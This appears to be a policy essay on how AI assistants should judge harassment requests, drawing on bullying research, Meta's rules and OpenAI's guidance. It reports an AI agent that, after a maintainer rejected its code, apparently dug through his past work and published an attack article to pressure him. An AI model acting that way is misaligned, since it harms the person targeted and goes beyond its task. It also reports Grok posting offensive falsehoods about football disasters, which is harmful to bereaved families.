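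The Australian Government instead committed to a duty of care that would require digital services to take reasonable steps to prevent harm resulting from their use. This is much closer to a foreseeable-harm test, but it applies to companies, not to individual speakers. That division is sensible, because a person who posts something cruel may deserve protection from a penalty if he was only careless, while a company that can predict how people will misuse its service should try to prevent that misuse even if it intends no harm. An AI developer writing a refusal policy is in the same position as such a company.

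### When nobody asks for an attack

All these tests assume that somebody asked for the content. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. An agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of actions with little supervision. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent submitted a small change to matplotlib's code, Shambaugh closed the submission, and the agent replied with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice.

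According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had searched Shambaugh's earlier work for material and accused him of hypocrisy and selfishness. *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, an article from the Casualty Actuarial Society, calls this "agentic cyberbullying". Shambaugh had an ordinary reason for rejecting the agent's code, since Matplotlib's policy required a human contributor.

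The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published the operator's account with his own analysis, and the AI Incident Database reproduces both in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, and when it reported comments on its code, usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". By this account, the operator did not request the article or read it before it was published, and afterwards told the agent only to act more professionally.

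Nobody has verified that the agent wrote the article without direction. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that it did, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved the article, and 5 percent that a human pretended to be an agent. The agent had worked continuously for 59 hours and produced long posts faster than a person could have researched them, and it later published an apology. But the operator could have sent it instructions at any time, and took six days to come forward. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* adds another reason for caution, which is that much of the supposed agent activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, clearly came from people.

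The file that defined the agent's personality included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Call things out". It also included an instruction not to be an asshole, and none to attack anyone. The agent could edit this file, and the operator said they didn't know when "Don't stand down" had been added or changed. The operator had therefore created some of the conditions for the article, but nobody has established that they wanted it.

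If the operator's account is true, the request was to fix bugs, so checking only the user's intent would reveal nothing wrong. Checking the agent's intent raises the question of whether a language model can intend anything, which a developer shouldn't have to settle to prevent such articles. It is more useful to consider the article's goal. Shambaugh describes it as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code, and a reader can recognise that purpose from the text without deciding what, if anything, the agent felt.

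The agent should therefore have applied the same test to its own plan as to a user's request. It was about to publish an article containing personal accusations against a named man, which did nothing to improve the code. A well-designed assistant would have refused to write that article for its operator, or at least offered to write a polite case for the change, and the article is just as harmful when nobody requests it.

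The operator was careless to give an agent a blog, a combative personality and instructions to respond without asking, but under a standard like Australia's, even indifference to the harm wouldn't amount to intent. Carelessness is a less convincing excuse once the operator knew about the reaction, yet by Shambaugh's account the agent kept running for six days after it published the article. A developer could reasonably hold users responsible if they learn that their agent is harassing someone and let it continue, whatever they originally intended. That would have been hard to enforce here, because the operator switched between models from several companies and none of them could see everything the agent did.

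Matias (2026) expects both unintentional and directed harassment by agents to become more common. Outsiders may often be unable to tell the two apart. Someone who wanted to attack a critic could give an agent a quarrelsome personality, set it to work on the critic's project and wait, without making a request that an assistant could refuse.

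## Can an assistant tell who holds the power?

An assistant usually can't tell whether the user or the target holds more power. It can recognise a prime minister's name, and a mention of homework suggests the target is a child. But when the user and the target are both unknown adults, it has only the user's side of the story. Even researchers who can question the people involved have trouble measuring power. An assistant can still use what it knows, as long as it doesn't treat a user's weakness as permission to attack someone.

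### Why power separates bullying from a quarrel

Of his three features of bullying, Olweus put most emphasis on the imbalance of power, which distinguishes bullying from other aggression. He wrote in 2013 that he had never thought of repetition as "an absolutely necessary criterion", according to *Bullying and the Abuse of Power* (2023), a research review by Andrews, Cillessen and colleagues.

The distinction matters because a fight between equals harms both of them, so each has a reason to stop. Bullies avoid most of that harm. According to Andrews and colleagues, bullies choose targets who are unlikely to hit back, find defenders or win sympathy, and they often gain popularity. Adults who overlook the imbalance tend to advise victims to fight back. That can make things worse, because the bully may retaliate to save face or wait until the victim's friends have gone home.

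An assistant faces the same problem when a boy writes that a classmate has mocked him for months and asks for a crushing reply. *Literature Review and Content Analysis of Bullying Assessments* (2025) excludes retaliation from bullying, so under that definition the assistant could write whatever he asks for. But if his story is true, a crushing reply may provoke the classmate to do something worse. If it is false, he may be the bully. *Bullying and Cyberbullying in Childhood and Adolescence* notes that aggressors sometimes present what they do as retaliation. In both cases, the assistant can offer a short, firm reply without insults and help him write a dated record of what happened for a teacher.

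Andrews and colleagues count allies and the norms of a classroom or society as sources of power, along with personal advantages such as strength and popularity. They also stress that power depends on the relationship and can change over time. A girl who dominates the debating club may be helpless in the changing room, and a boy whose friends protect him loses much of that protection when they move to another school. *The persistent and pervasive impact of being bullied in childhood and adolescence* adds that children may be at risk simply because they have just joined a school or belong to a minority.

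The same review limits bullying to people of the same age group, so by its definition a teacher who abuses a pupil is not bullying him. This makes sense for researchers who study relations between children, but it excludes some of the largest power differences at a school. If a developer copied the definition literally, it would give an assistant no reason to refuse a teacher who asked for a mocking poem about a pupil.

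### Whose view of the power counts?

Differences in size are easy to see, but *How do we identify potential perpetrators of indirect bullying* notes that differences in status among pupils are not. Researchers have also found status harder to measure than physical power when they use questionnaires. *Measuring 8 to 12 year old children's self-report of power imbalance* separated physical power (age, size, strength and toughness) from social power, such as belonging to the popular group. The physical items fitted together consistently, but the social items about being clever, good-looking or good at sport did not, although many children said the bully was better at sport than they were.

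Nelson, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *Preadolescent children's perception of power imbalance in bullying*, wrote that researchers still had not agreed on how to measure the imbalance as children perceive it. Many questionnaires include no questions about power. According to *Literature Review and Content Analysis of Bullying Assessments*, items in existing assessments covered repetition and intent about half the time but power only about a quarter of the time.

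Olweus thought that victims themselves were the best judges of the imbalance. Their judgments are informative. In Ybarra and colleagues' American survey, half of the victims who considered the other person more powerful said the mistreatment happened repeatedly, compared with 16 percent of the other victims. But someone who is mistreated every week may come to see the other person as powerful because of it.

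Menin, Guarini and colleagues (2021), in *Was that (cyber)bullying?*, found that victims felt more bullied when they felt more dominated by the other person. They asked 899 Italian pupils aged 11 to 16 about incidents in their own lives. Victims rated their relative power (how important, liked or strong they were compared with the other person), how far that person dominated them, and how strongly they felt bullied. Each extra point on the five-point domination scale went with about half a point more on the five-point scale for feeling bullied, both offline (0.49) and online (0.55). Relative power made no clear difference in either setting.

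This result doesn't show that power is irrelevant. Menin and colleagues included domination and relative power in the same model, so if a popular boy makes others feel bullied by making them feel dominated, that appears as an effect of domination rather than of relative power. "Dominated" and "bullied" are also close in meaning, and some pupils may have given the same answer twice. But the result suggests that an assistant would learn little about a target's experience from knowing who is taller or better liked.

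The strongest evidence for the importance of power online has a similar weakness. Palladino, Menesini and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Severity of Cyberbullying*, had 1,964 adolescents in Estonia, Germany, Italy and Turkey rate the severity of invented incidents that varied in intent, repetition, power imbalance, publicity and anonymity. Power imbalance affected the ratings most. However, the scenarios conveyed a power imbalance by saying that the target "was upset and didn't know how to defend him/herself", and the lack of one by saying that the target didn't care. Most people would call a message worse if it upset somebody, regardless of who had more power.

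Palladino and colleagues revised a questionnaire from a 2012 study led by Ersilia Menesini. In that study, adolescents in six European countries treated power imbalance as the most important feature of cyberbullying, followed by intent and then repetition. If the original wording was similar, the same doubt applies to the 2012 result.

When pupils define cyberbullying in their own words, they may not mention power at all. In *Beyond the Surface* (Menabò, Ginocchio and colleagues, 2025), 220 Italian pupils discussed bullying in general in 16 focus groups, and more than three quarters of the groups raised power imbalance. Some pupils thought the bully might only be pretending to be stronger. *How Italian Middle School Adolescents Conceptualize and Navigate Cyberbullying* apparently describes the same pupils, since the numbers of groups, boys and girls match. Asked about cyberbullying, they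 talked about hostile messages, content that spreads out of control and anonymous attackers, but did not explicitly name power.

The paper's explanation is that pupils may already regard a large audience or an attacker's anonymity as a form of power. One pupil did say that people with few followers get picked on, which seems to describe a power imbalance without using the term. But eleven-year-olds may simply find power less important online.

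### Does being online give the attacker power?

Researchers disagree about what gives a bully power online. Menin and colleagues cite a focus-group study which concluded that better technical skills let people bully online whatever their position offline. Others argue that the internet itself favours the attacker, who can stay anonymous, feels less inhibited and can publish posts that last. *Bullying and Cyberbullying in Childhood and Adolescence* gives perhaps the clearest case: a child is not in an equal conflict with someone who controls humiliating images of them, even if the two were equals before.

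Each of these arguments is plausible, but if anonymity, a lasting post or a large audience is enough for a power imbalance, then nearly every online insult involves one, and the criterion no longer separates bullying from a quarrel. Anonymity also protects weak people, such as an apprentice who reports a violent foreman. People also differ in how threatening they find it. Palladino and colleagues found that anonymity made German adolescents feel insecure, while Italians found an anonymous attack less threatening than adolescents in the other countries did. Whether an attack was public had no effect on its perceived severity once the researchers took the other features into account.

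A narrower definition of power works better. An attacker has power online if the target can't identify him, can't get the material removed or can't reach the people who have seen it. An assistant can sometimes predict from a request whether any of these will be true. For example, a user who wants a rumour about a classmate rewritten so that nobody recognises his style is asking for help to stay anonymous, which would make it hard for the classmate to answer him.

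### A manager and an employee

Suppose Helen Marsh manages a warehouse shift and Owen Pike works on it. Owen asks an assistant to write a staff chat post calling Helen useless, lazy and an embarrassment to the company. Helen asks for the same post about Owen. Neither mentions who is in charge.

The two posts are very different by Olweus's third criterion, an imbalance of power. Helen sets Owen's hours and may write his next reference, so he would find it hard to answer her in front of the whole shift. Helen can answer Owen easily, and can probably discipline him. But the assistant sees only two names and the same three insults. If it asked about their jobs, Owen would gladly say that Helen is his boss, because that makes him sympathetic, but Helen could lie and say that Owen is her boss.

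Their job titles wouldn't settle who holds the power anyway. Helen may be in her first month, and Owen may have twenty friends on the shift who will stop talking to her if he suggests it. Andrews and colleagues mention that nurses face bullying from patients as well as from doctors and other nurses, although patients have no authority over them. Suppose Owen, angry about a missed promotion, starts sending Helen messages about her divorce at two every morning. He is harassing her even though he is the weaker party, because her authority over the rota doesn't make the messages any easier to read.

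The assistant should therefore refuse both posts, which only degrade a named person in front of colleagues. It could offer to help Owen write a complaint to Helen's manager, or help Helen prepare for a private conversation about Owen's work. It can do this without knowing which of them has more power.

Power matters more when the content is milder. Suppose Owen wants a limerick for the staff chat about how Helen always cancels people's leave the night before, and Helen wants one about how Owen keeps asking for leave. These requests contain evidence about power, because only someone with authority can cancel leave. Owen's limerick would mock how Helen uses her position, while Helen's would mock him for requesting time off, in front of colleagues who might want to ask too. The assistant could reasonably write Owen's limerick and suggest that Helen post a reminder of the leave rules instead.

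Owen may have invented the cancelled leave, but his colleagues would know if he had. This test also avoids the main problem with asking about status, that a user can just claim to be weak. It depends on whether the joke is about the target's use of power, and the user can't easily change that without changing the joke.

### Meta's partial solution

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has to make similar decisions without knowing most of its users. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment*, in the version current in November 2026, relies mainly on fame and age. It defines public figures as state and national officials, candidates for those offices, people with more than a million followers and people who receive substantial news coverage. People known mainly for journalism or activism, or who became famous involuntarily, are "limited scope" public figures and get more protection than other public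 figures. Private adults get more still, and private children get the most.

The table shows whether Meta removes four kinds of content under this policy. Its other policies may cover some of the gaps.

| Content about the person | Adult public figure | Adult known mainly for journalism or activism | Private adult | Private child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling them to kill themselves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
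| Comparing them to a rat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calling them lazy or incompetent | No | No | If they report it | Yes |
| Accusing them of theft | No | No | No | Yes |

Meta removes content that mocks an adult public figure's medical condition, or calls their appearance inferior, only if someone purposefully exposes them to it, for instance by tagging them. An assistant could similarly agree to write a rude verse about a minister's ears for a party, but refuse if the user plans to send it to the minister.

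The tiers are practical because nobody has to investigate a relationship to apply them. An assistant will recognise most national politicians, and requests about children often mention a school. But the tiers are fixed categories, like OpenAI's list of protected groups, and they are a crude measure of power. A make-up artist with 1.1 million followers is a public figure, while a town councillor who decides planning applications may not be. On a literal reading of the tiers, the councillor could report a resident's post calling him incompetent and have it removed.

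Fame and age don't distinguish Helen from Owen, since both are private adults. Meta would treat their posts identically and remove either one if its target complained. This part of the policy depends heavily on complaints. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that automated systems have more trouble detecting bullying because it is so personal, so the company also relies on people to report it.

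An assistant gets no such reports. If it assumed that every private adult would complain, it couldn't help a tenant write that her landlord is unreliable. If it assumed that nobody would, it would write both posts for the warehouse chat. Developers can copy the top and bottom of Meta's scale, but most requests about ordinary adults fall in the middle, where developers need a test based on the content.

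### Satire and pile-ons

People have good reasons to allow harsher treatment of the powerful. A minister's decisions affect millions of people, most of whom will never meet her, and ridicule is one of the few ways they can reply. She can answer them through her press office and on the evening news. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered a parody in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell described drunken incest with his mother. The court held that a public figure can't win damages for the emotional distress a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher made knowingly or recklessly. It reasoned that political cartoonists often mean to hurt their subjects, so a rule against hurtful intent would threaten them too.

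An assistant doesn't have to write everything a court would protect. It can decline the incest joke and still write a song about the minister's broken promises on housing. But an assistant that refused all mockery of politicians would protect the people who need protection least, and be useless to satirists.

The argument for latitude is weaker when many people attack the same person. Each may have far less power than the minister, so none would meet Olweus's third criterion alone, but together they outnumber her. Weak attackers are not unusual online, since Ziems and colleagues' labellers saw a more powerful author in only 3.1 percent of tweets, though their agreement on this was poor. Requiring a more powerful attacker would leave politicians and most other well-known people with almost no protection.

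People can also be famous without having any power. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered a post that joked about injuries a woman had suffered in a violent attack. Meta understood the post to imply that she had deserved them. Meta classed her as a limited scope public figure and removed the post. Journalists are in a somewhat similar position, since many have a large audience but no staff to read their messages. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that Facebook decided in October 2021 to count journalists and activists as "involuntary" public figures and increase their protection, because they are in the public eye for their work and not for their public personas.

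Until May 2019, Facebook's bullying rules did not apply to public figures, although its separate harassment rules did. Meta now removes severe attacks on anyone. When a coordinated mass harassment campaign targets someone through an inbox or personal profile, the company applies its standards for private individuals, even if the target is famous. It also gives wider protection to people at higher risk of offline harm, including election officials and human rights defenders.

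The company therefore still gives people latitude for public criticism, but less when they direct abuse at someone personally. This is a sensible model for assistants, even though they can't see the other people in a campaign. An assistant can help write a savage sketch about a minister's policies however she feels about it, but it should refuse to write a message to her about her miscarriage, because the message has nothing to do with her power and she would have to read it alone.

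### The power an assistant adds

An assistant can change the balance of power that existed before the request. Hinduja and Patchin list quick wit as one advantage, and any user can get it from an assistant in seconds. Technical skill matters less when an assistant can explain how to do something or do it for the user. A boy who could never think of a good insult can get fifty, and a man with no friends can produce messages that seem to come from many people.

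Targets can use assistants too. A cleaner who speaks little English can write a formal complaint about her supervisor in fluent English, and a bullied pupil can get help explaining to his parents what is happening. An assistant's fluency probably helps weaker people at least as much as stronger ones, since people with status could often already turn to good writers or confident friends.

Speed and volume seem to help attackers more than their targets. A user can generate ten false stories about a colleague in a minute, but the colleague may need a week to disprove one of them, and an assistant can't restore the trust of people who believed it. Volume can also defeat some of her defences. Facebook's *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021) lists tools for managing abuse, including Hidden Words, which filters messages containing particular terms. An attacker who can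 ask for the same insult in a hundred wordings will get some of them past the filter.

None of the studies discussed here measures how far assistants shift the balance of power in practice, so we shouldn't assume that assistants mostly help bullies. But a developer can judge how much power an output would add more easily than it can judge the relationship behind the request. A fake nude gives its maker control over a humiliating image, even if the girl in it is the most popular in her year. One limerick about cancelled leave adds little to what Owen could have said in the canteen. Sixty complaints about Helen, each in the voice of a different colleague, would make it seem that sixty people backed him, and the assistant should refuse to write them even if everything he says about her is true.

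## What if the content is not aimed at a specific person?

An assistant can't apply Olweus's definition to content that isn't aimed at a specific person, because repetition, intent to harm and an imbalance of power all describe a relation between an aggressor and a victim. The developer still has to decide how the assistant should handle such requests, since a user who is refused can delete the name and ask again. For example, an older boy could ask for a funny rhyme about "a boy who smells" and recite it to his victim in the corridor.

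Most hostile content that involves no real person should fall outside the harassment rule, though other rules may forbid it. The harassment rule should still apply when content identifies someone without naming them, or when it only makes sense as an attack on somebody the user will choose later.

### Nobody to apply the features to

A user might ask for fifty insults about bad haircuts and give no reason. He hasn't attacked anyone, so there is no repetition to count, and a list of fifty insults is not a series of attacks. There is also no victim whose strength could be compared with his. Intent is slightly easier to apply, because a person can mean to hurt whoever comes along, like someone who stretches a wire across a cycle path. But a user who has only collected insults hasn't tried to use them on anyone.

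A rule that requires all three of Olweus's criteria would therefore not classify the request as harassment. That is correct for Olweus's purposes, because his questionnaire records only what pupils report. But the content could still be harmful, and the rule would give the same result for a set of threats with a blank for the victim's name.

Looking for the features in the text itself would be worse. The list about haircuts contains none of them. A novelist's bully may enjoy tormenting a weaker boy throughout the book, so her novel contains all three, and an assistant would be more likely to refuse to help her the more accurately she portrayed bullying.

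### Lists, templates and fictional bullies

Generic insults are the easiest case. Anyone can find hundreds online or in a joke book, so an assistant that refuses to write more prevents very little harm and annoys people who want them for a party game or a pantomime villain. This argument is much weaker for content about a particular person, because that content usually doesn't exist yet. If the assistant refuses to write a rhyme about the younger boy in the gym, he may never have to hear one.

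A template is more worrying. A user might ask for ten messages, each nastier than the last, with blanks for a name, a school and "something they are ashamed of", and a note to send one every evening. The user may not have picked a victim yet, but has already planned the repetition, and it is hard to think of a kind use for the last blank. UNESCO's *Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence in an Era of Generative AI* (2023) lists automated harassment campaigns as a possible effect of generative AI, and draws on experiments with templates for gender-based harassment.

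A request for templates can also hide bulk production. Someone who asks for ten opening lines, ten insults and ten closing lines can combine them into 1,000 different messages. He could have written the thirty phrases himself in an evening, so the assistant only saves him some effort. It helps him more if he doesn't speak the victim's language.

A blank alone is poor evidence of bad intent, however. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at OpenAI built a moderation classifier. Early versions confidently rated the phrase "black women" as hateful. To correct this, the researchers wrote template sentences with a blank for the subject, such as one calling the subject selfish. The sentence was hateful with an ethnic group in the blank and harmless with an object such as "black blanket". The classifier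 could then learn that neither the insult nor the group was hateful by itself. Adding 69,000 curated examples raised its score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 out of 1, on a measure that combines precision and recall.

Those templates had blanks for groups and objects, while the ten evening messages have blanks for a school and a secret. An assistant can learn more from what a blank is meant to contain than from its presence.

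The assistant should normally help write dialogue for a fictional bully, even if the dialogue is vicious. But a user can redirect it at a real person. He might ask for a scene in which a bully corners a boy called Daniel about his father being in prison, and then write, "Take out the narration and change Daniel to Callum." That leaves a few insults addressed to "you", each short enough to text. Novelists rename characters too, but they rarely want the story removed, so the assistant should judge what would remain after the edit.

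### Insults about groups

Insults about a group can still hurt particular people. In March 2026, users of the social media platform X asked its chatbot Grok for "vulgar" posts about football clubs. Grok falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 of them died, according to Sky Sports. Gulf News' *Liverpool and Manchester United make complaints to X over posts* reports that another user wanted a post about Manchester United supporters that would "really try to offend them". Grok responded with one about the 1958 Munich air disaster. Sports Illustrated reported that both clubs complained and X took posts down.

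Football supporters are not a protected group under OpenAI's hate rules, and the company's October 2025 rule on abuse covered only individuals. Its moderation category is wider and would presumably cover supporters, as it does the chess players in its example. Olweus's definition requires intent, which is unusually clear here because the user announced it. The definition also requires an imbalance of power, but nobody can sensibly compare the power of one anonymous user with that of several million supporters.

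OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Offensive and Harmful Content About Football Tragedies* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists both clubs' fans among those harmed. The entry's summary is itself AI-generated, so it carries little authority. It also treats the harm as too evenly spread. Survivors and bereaved families have the most reason to be hurt by a lie about Hillsborough, and they are far fewer than Liverpool's supporters and much easier to identify. Nobody needs protection from the old joke that Manchester United supporters all live in Surrey, even though it is also about an unprotected group and people tell it to annoy.

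An assistant should consider whether an insult about a large group mainly affects a few real people within it. It should take the same care with small groups, because a poem about "the girls in the netball team" names no one but may be about only seven people.

One of the Grok requests did name someone. A user asked for a vulgar roast of the Liverpool forward Diogo Jota, who had died in a car crash with his brother, and called Jota a "brother killer". Olweus's definition doesn't fit this request either, because the roast could distress Jota's family but not Jota himself. Anthropic's ban on celebrating people's suffering suits such posts better than any definition of bullying. It also mattered that Grok's output appeared as posts on X, whereas a user who gets a draft in a private chat still has to decide whether to publish it.

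Content about protected groups is simpler, because developers already have rules for it. OpenAI made its 2025 ban on hateful content a hard rule, but its rule on abuse was only a default. The assistant therefore had a firmer instruction to refuse a leaflet insulting all Muslims than a cruel poem about one man, even though the leaflet might never reach a single Muslim. This ordering makes more sense if hateful content encourages people to mistreat others later, because it can then do harm without having a specific victim.

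### People whom nobody has named

Some content targets a specific person without naming them. For example, a girl might ask for a funny story for her class chat about a boy who gets free lunches, has a lisp and arrives at school in his mother's bread van. The assistant can't tell whether the boy is real, but everyone in the chat will know who he is. Olweus's three features apply to him just as they would if she had named him.

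English libel law has long dealt with a similar problem. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had printed a comic article about an invented churchwarden called Artemus Jones. A real barrister had the same name, and friends of his thought the article was about him. The writer said he had never heard of the barrister, but the House of Lords upheld the damages because liability depended on how readers understood the article.

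An assistant can ask the same question about a story's intended readers. A character is more likely to be a real person if the readers all know one another, or if the story includes oddly specific details that do little for the plot. The bread van could be a nice comic touch, but in a story for a class chat it is also a reason for caution. The assistant could change the details, for example by making the boy an astronaut who is afraid of heights. If the girl only wanted to make her class laugh, she loses very little. If she insists on the lisp and the van, the boy is much more likely to be real, and the assistant should stop.

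### Does the content make harassment more likely?

If there is no victim yet, a developer can try to predict whether there will be one. Markov and colleagues did this in their 2022 definition of harassment, which covered content that "may be used to torment or annoy individuals in real life" or could "make harassment more likely to occur". The definition did not require repetition, intent or a power imbalance, and the individuals could be people nobody had yet chosen as targets. The phrase "in real life" sensibly excludes harm to characters in a novel.

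Taken literally, the definition is far too broad, because people may use a holiday photograph, a phone number or a dictionary to annoy someone. "More likely" also needs a comparison. A developer could ask how likely somebody is to misuse the content, or how much the assistant's help raises that likelihood. Some people will certainly use generic insults unkindly, but most of them would have found other insults anyway. A guide to running forty fake accounts against a critic would have fewer users, but some of them couldn't have run the accounts without it. How much the assistant's help raises the likelihood is therefore the better measure, although no one can calculate it precisely.

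Perspective, an automated tool for rating online comments, also relies on a prediction. Markov and colleagues quote its definition of toxicity, which includes being "likely to make people leave a discussion". This prediction is easier to make because the comment already has an audience.

OpenAI no longer uses its 2022 definition of harassment, which mentioned what the content may be used for. When the paper appeared, OpenAI had not yet released the harassment category to the public because it was still improving it. OpenAI now describes the category as harassing language toward "any target". The words "incites" and "promotes" in the current description still refer to what other people might do. It is unclear whether a blank left for a name counts as a target.

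The original classifier was also much worse at detecting harassment than hateful content. On samples of OpenAI's real traffic, it scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on harassment, depending on the training method, and between 0.82 and 0.84 on hateful content. Harassment made up 0.55 percent of a random sample and hateful content only 0.17 percent, so rarity probably doesn't explain the gap. A likelier reason is that the labellers had less guidance on harassment. The published taxonomy divided hateful content into four subcategories but didn't divide harassment at all, and Markov and colleagues write that subcategories can greatly reduce disagreement.

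OpenAI masked anything that might identify a person before choosing traffic to label. This was good for privacy, but if it removed names, an insult about a real colleague would have looked almost the same as a template with a blank for the name. A classifier trained on such examples could hardly learn to treat them differently.

### Who needs hostile text?

Some people need hostile text to reduce bullying. A teacher may want six realistic taunts so her pupils can practise answering them. Kazemi and colleagues compared synthetic bullying dialogues with teenagers' role-plays, so they needed models that would write the bully's lines. Markov and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate examples of harmful text where real ones were scarce. If GPT-3 had refused, they would have had to wait for more real examples or pay people to invent them.

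Moderation datasets also need sentences that resemble abuse but aren't, such as "Threatening to kill all immigrants will get you thrown in jail." An assistant that refuses anything containing hostile words can't write these sentences or the abusive ones.

But a claim to be building a dataset doesn't justify unlimited output. Markov and colleagues also added twice as much noisy synthetic text as they had labelled data, and the classifier got worse. Earlier studies had found that such data helped, though many had started with few or no real examples. The curated templates worked because the researchers had designed them to correct a known mistake.

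A classifier's label isn't enough to decide what an assistant should do with such text. Markov and colleagues point out that their system would label "I will kill you" as violence, although the sentence may be acceptable in fiction. Their taxonomy exempted hate speech quoted for commentary but listed no such exemption for harassment. A developer who blocked everything with a high harassment score might therefore block the teacher's worksheet.

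The October 2025 Model Spec handles teaching about hateful content better than fiction that contains it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites, along with an explanation of why it is harmful. The assistant should quote the propaganda and explain it, but would break the rule if it gave the quotation without the criticism. The exception for hateful content covers "critical, analytical, or otherwise educational contexts" but doesn't mention art, although the rule on erotica and gore does. Whether a novelist can get help writing a racist bully therefore depends on whether the model counts her novel as critical. OpenAI may have changed this in its October 2026 revision.

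### Two possible rules

The simpler rule is that untargeted content isn't harassment, and that other rules should deal with anything else wrong with it. This rule is easy to apply and protects fiction, lessons and jokes. OpenAI's 2025 rule on political persuasion already distinguished content by its target. Under that rule, the assistant could write a speech supporting a candidate for a general audience, but not a letter playing on the insecurities of a neighbour called John. For harassment, such a rule would let users avoid a refusal by deleting names. It would also permit the ten evening messages, unless one of them contained a threat or broke some other rule.

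The alternative is to judge content by how easily someone could redirect it at a real person. This catches the template, but it gets most other cases wrong. Generic insults are the easiest to redirect because they fit anyone, but for the same reason they usually hurt less. The bread van story fits only one boy and would hurt him far more, but nobody could redirect it at anyone else.

| Content | If only targeted content is harassment | If ease of redirection decides | A better response |
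|---|---|---|---|
| Generic insults | Allow | Refuse | Usually help |
| Template with blanks for a school and a secret | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Dialogue for a fictional bully | Allow | Often refuse | Help, unless the user turns it into messages |
| Insults about football supporters | Allow, unless another rule applies | Depends on whether they would fit one supporter | Help with banter, but not with lies about the dead |
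| Hateful content about a protected group | Refuse under hate rules | Refuse under hate rules | Refuse, except in a suitable context |
| Cruel story about an unnamed but recognisable boy | Allow, if a target must have a name | Allow, because it fits nobody else | Change the details or refuse |

OpenAI reached opposite results in two 2025 examples where a user could pose as the target to get content about that person. In one, a 41-year-old father asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The assistant should give him only general arguments, because OpenAI expects that people would otherwise pose as whoever they hoped to manipulate. In the other, a balding professor asks for a roast. OpenAI wants the assistant to write it, even though a student could make the same request in the first person and get jokes tailored to the professor.

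Both results are defensible, because a few jokes about a hairline do little harm whoever they are used on, while effective manipulation of voters could do a great deal. An assistant should therefore give less weight to how easily someone could redirect the content than to how much harm it would then do and how much of the user's work would already be done.

By that standard, the assistant should probably write the older boy's rhyme about "a boy who smells". Many children's books have smelly characters, and the younger boy's classmates could have made up anything the rhyme says about him. Some boys will get a rhyme to bully with this way, but preventing that would mean refusing everyone who wants a poem about a smelly character, and the older boy could still find one in the school library.

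## How would rules built on the three features sort actual requests?

Rules built on Olweus's three features sort the same requests well or badly depending on what the assistant assumes about facts it can't know. Across nine sample requests, an assistant that requires all three features refuses nothing if it treats unknown features as absent, and makes no mistakes if it treats them as present. That perfect score depends on the sample, because adding one ordinary request produces a mistake. A rule based on severity and foreseeable harm makes mistakes that are less serious, but not many fewer of them. Tests of AI models can't show which rule is best, because they seldom score harassment separately and their definitions leave out repetition and power.

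### Nine requests

In the table, "present" means the request gives good evidence of the feature. "Absent" means the evidence points the other way, or there is no real victim for the feature to apply to. "Unknowable" covers every other case. These marks are judgements, and another reader might change a few of them.

The last column shows what the developers' published policies imply. An answer is marked "explicit" if a policy or a published example more or less settles it, and "inferred" if it is an interpretation of general wording.

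| Request | Repetition | Intent | Power imbalance | What the policies imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taunts for a boy whom the user says he mocks every day | Present | Present | Unknowable | Refuse (explicit) |
| One message to a former partner, as cruel as possible | Unknowable | Present | Unknowable | Refuse (inferred) |
| 200 insults to post in a streamer's replies from a dozen accounts | Present, because planned | Present | Unknowable | Refuse (explicit) |
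| A roast of the user | Absent | Absent | Absent | Help (explicit) |
| A junior employee's angry letter to his manager | Unknowable | Unknowable | Absent | Help (inferred) |
| This week's sketch about the prime minister for a weekly satire show | Present | Unknowable | Absent | Help (inferred) |
| A list of insults about nobody | Absent | Absent | Absent | Help (inferred) |
| A bully's lines in a novel | Absent | Absent | Absent | Help (inferred) |
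| A fake confession to theft in a named classmate's words, with no reason given | Unknowable | Unknowable | Unknowable | Refuse (explicit) |

Anthropic's rules cover the fake confession most clearly. They ban impersonating real people to "falsely attribute content", except in clearly disclosed parody, satire or fiction. They also ban fake accounts that mislead people about how many others hold a view, which covers the streamer. The exception for satire applies only to the rule on impersonation, and the ban on humiliating individuals has no exception. The table is based on the assumption that Anthropic doesn't want to stop comedians from mocking a prime minister. For the taunts, it follows OpenAI's usage policies, although a literal reading of the company's 2025 rule on abuse might allow them.

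None of the nine requests clearly involves a power imbalance. The boy who puts up with mockery every day probably can't defend himself, but the user hasn't said so, and the boy may return the mockery just as often.

Ten of the 27 marks are "unknowable", and seven of those ten belong to the four requests that the assistant should refuse. This pattern may extend beyond these examples, because people with a harmless purpose often mention what makes it harmless, such as that they are writing a novel or want jokes about themselves. Someone who wants a fake confession has no reason to explain why they want it.

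### Four rules

An assistant could apply any of four rules to these requests. It could refuse when all three features are present, when any one is present, or when the user intends to harm a real target. Or it could ignore the features and weigh how severe the content is against the harm it would foreseeably do to a real person.

The next table counts each rule's over-refusals and its misses (requests that the rule allows but the policies imply refusing). The severity rule doesn't use the three features, so its row shows the results when the assistant resolves doubts about harm in the user's favour (left) or against the user (right).

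| Rule | Unknowable counted as absent | Unknowable counted as present |
|---|---|---|
| All three features | 4 misses | No mistakes |
| Any one feature | 1 miss (fake confession), 1 over-refusal (satire) | 2 over-refusals (letter, satire) |
| Intent plus a real target | 1 miss (fake confession) | 2 over-refusals (letter, satire) |
| Severity and foreseeable harm | 1 miss (message to former partner) | 1 over-refusal (letter) |

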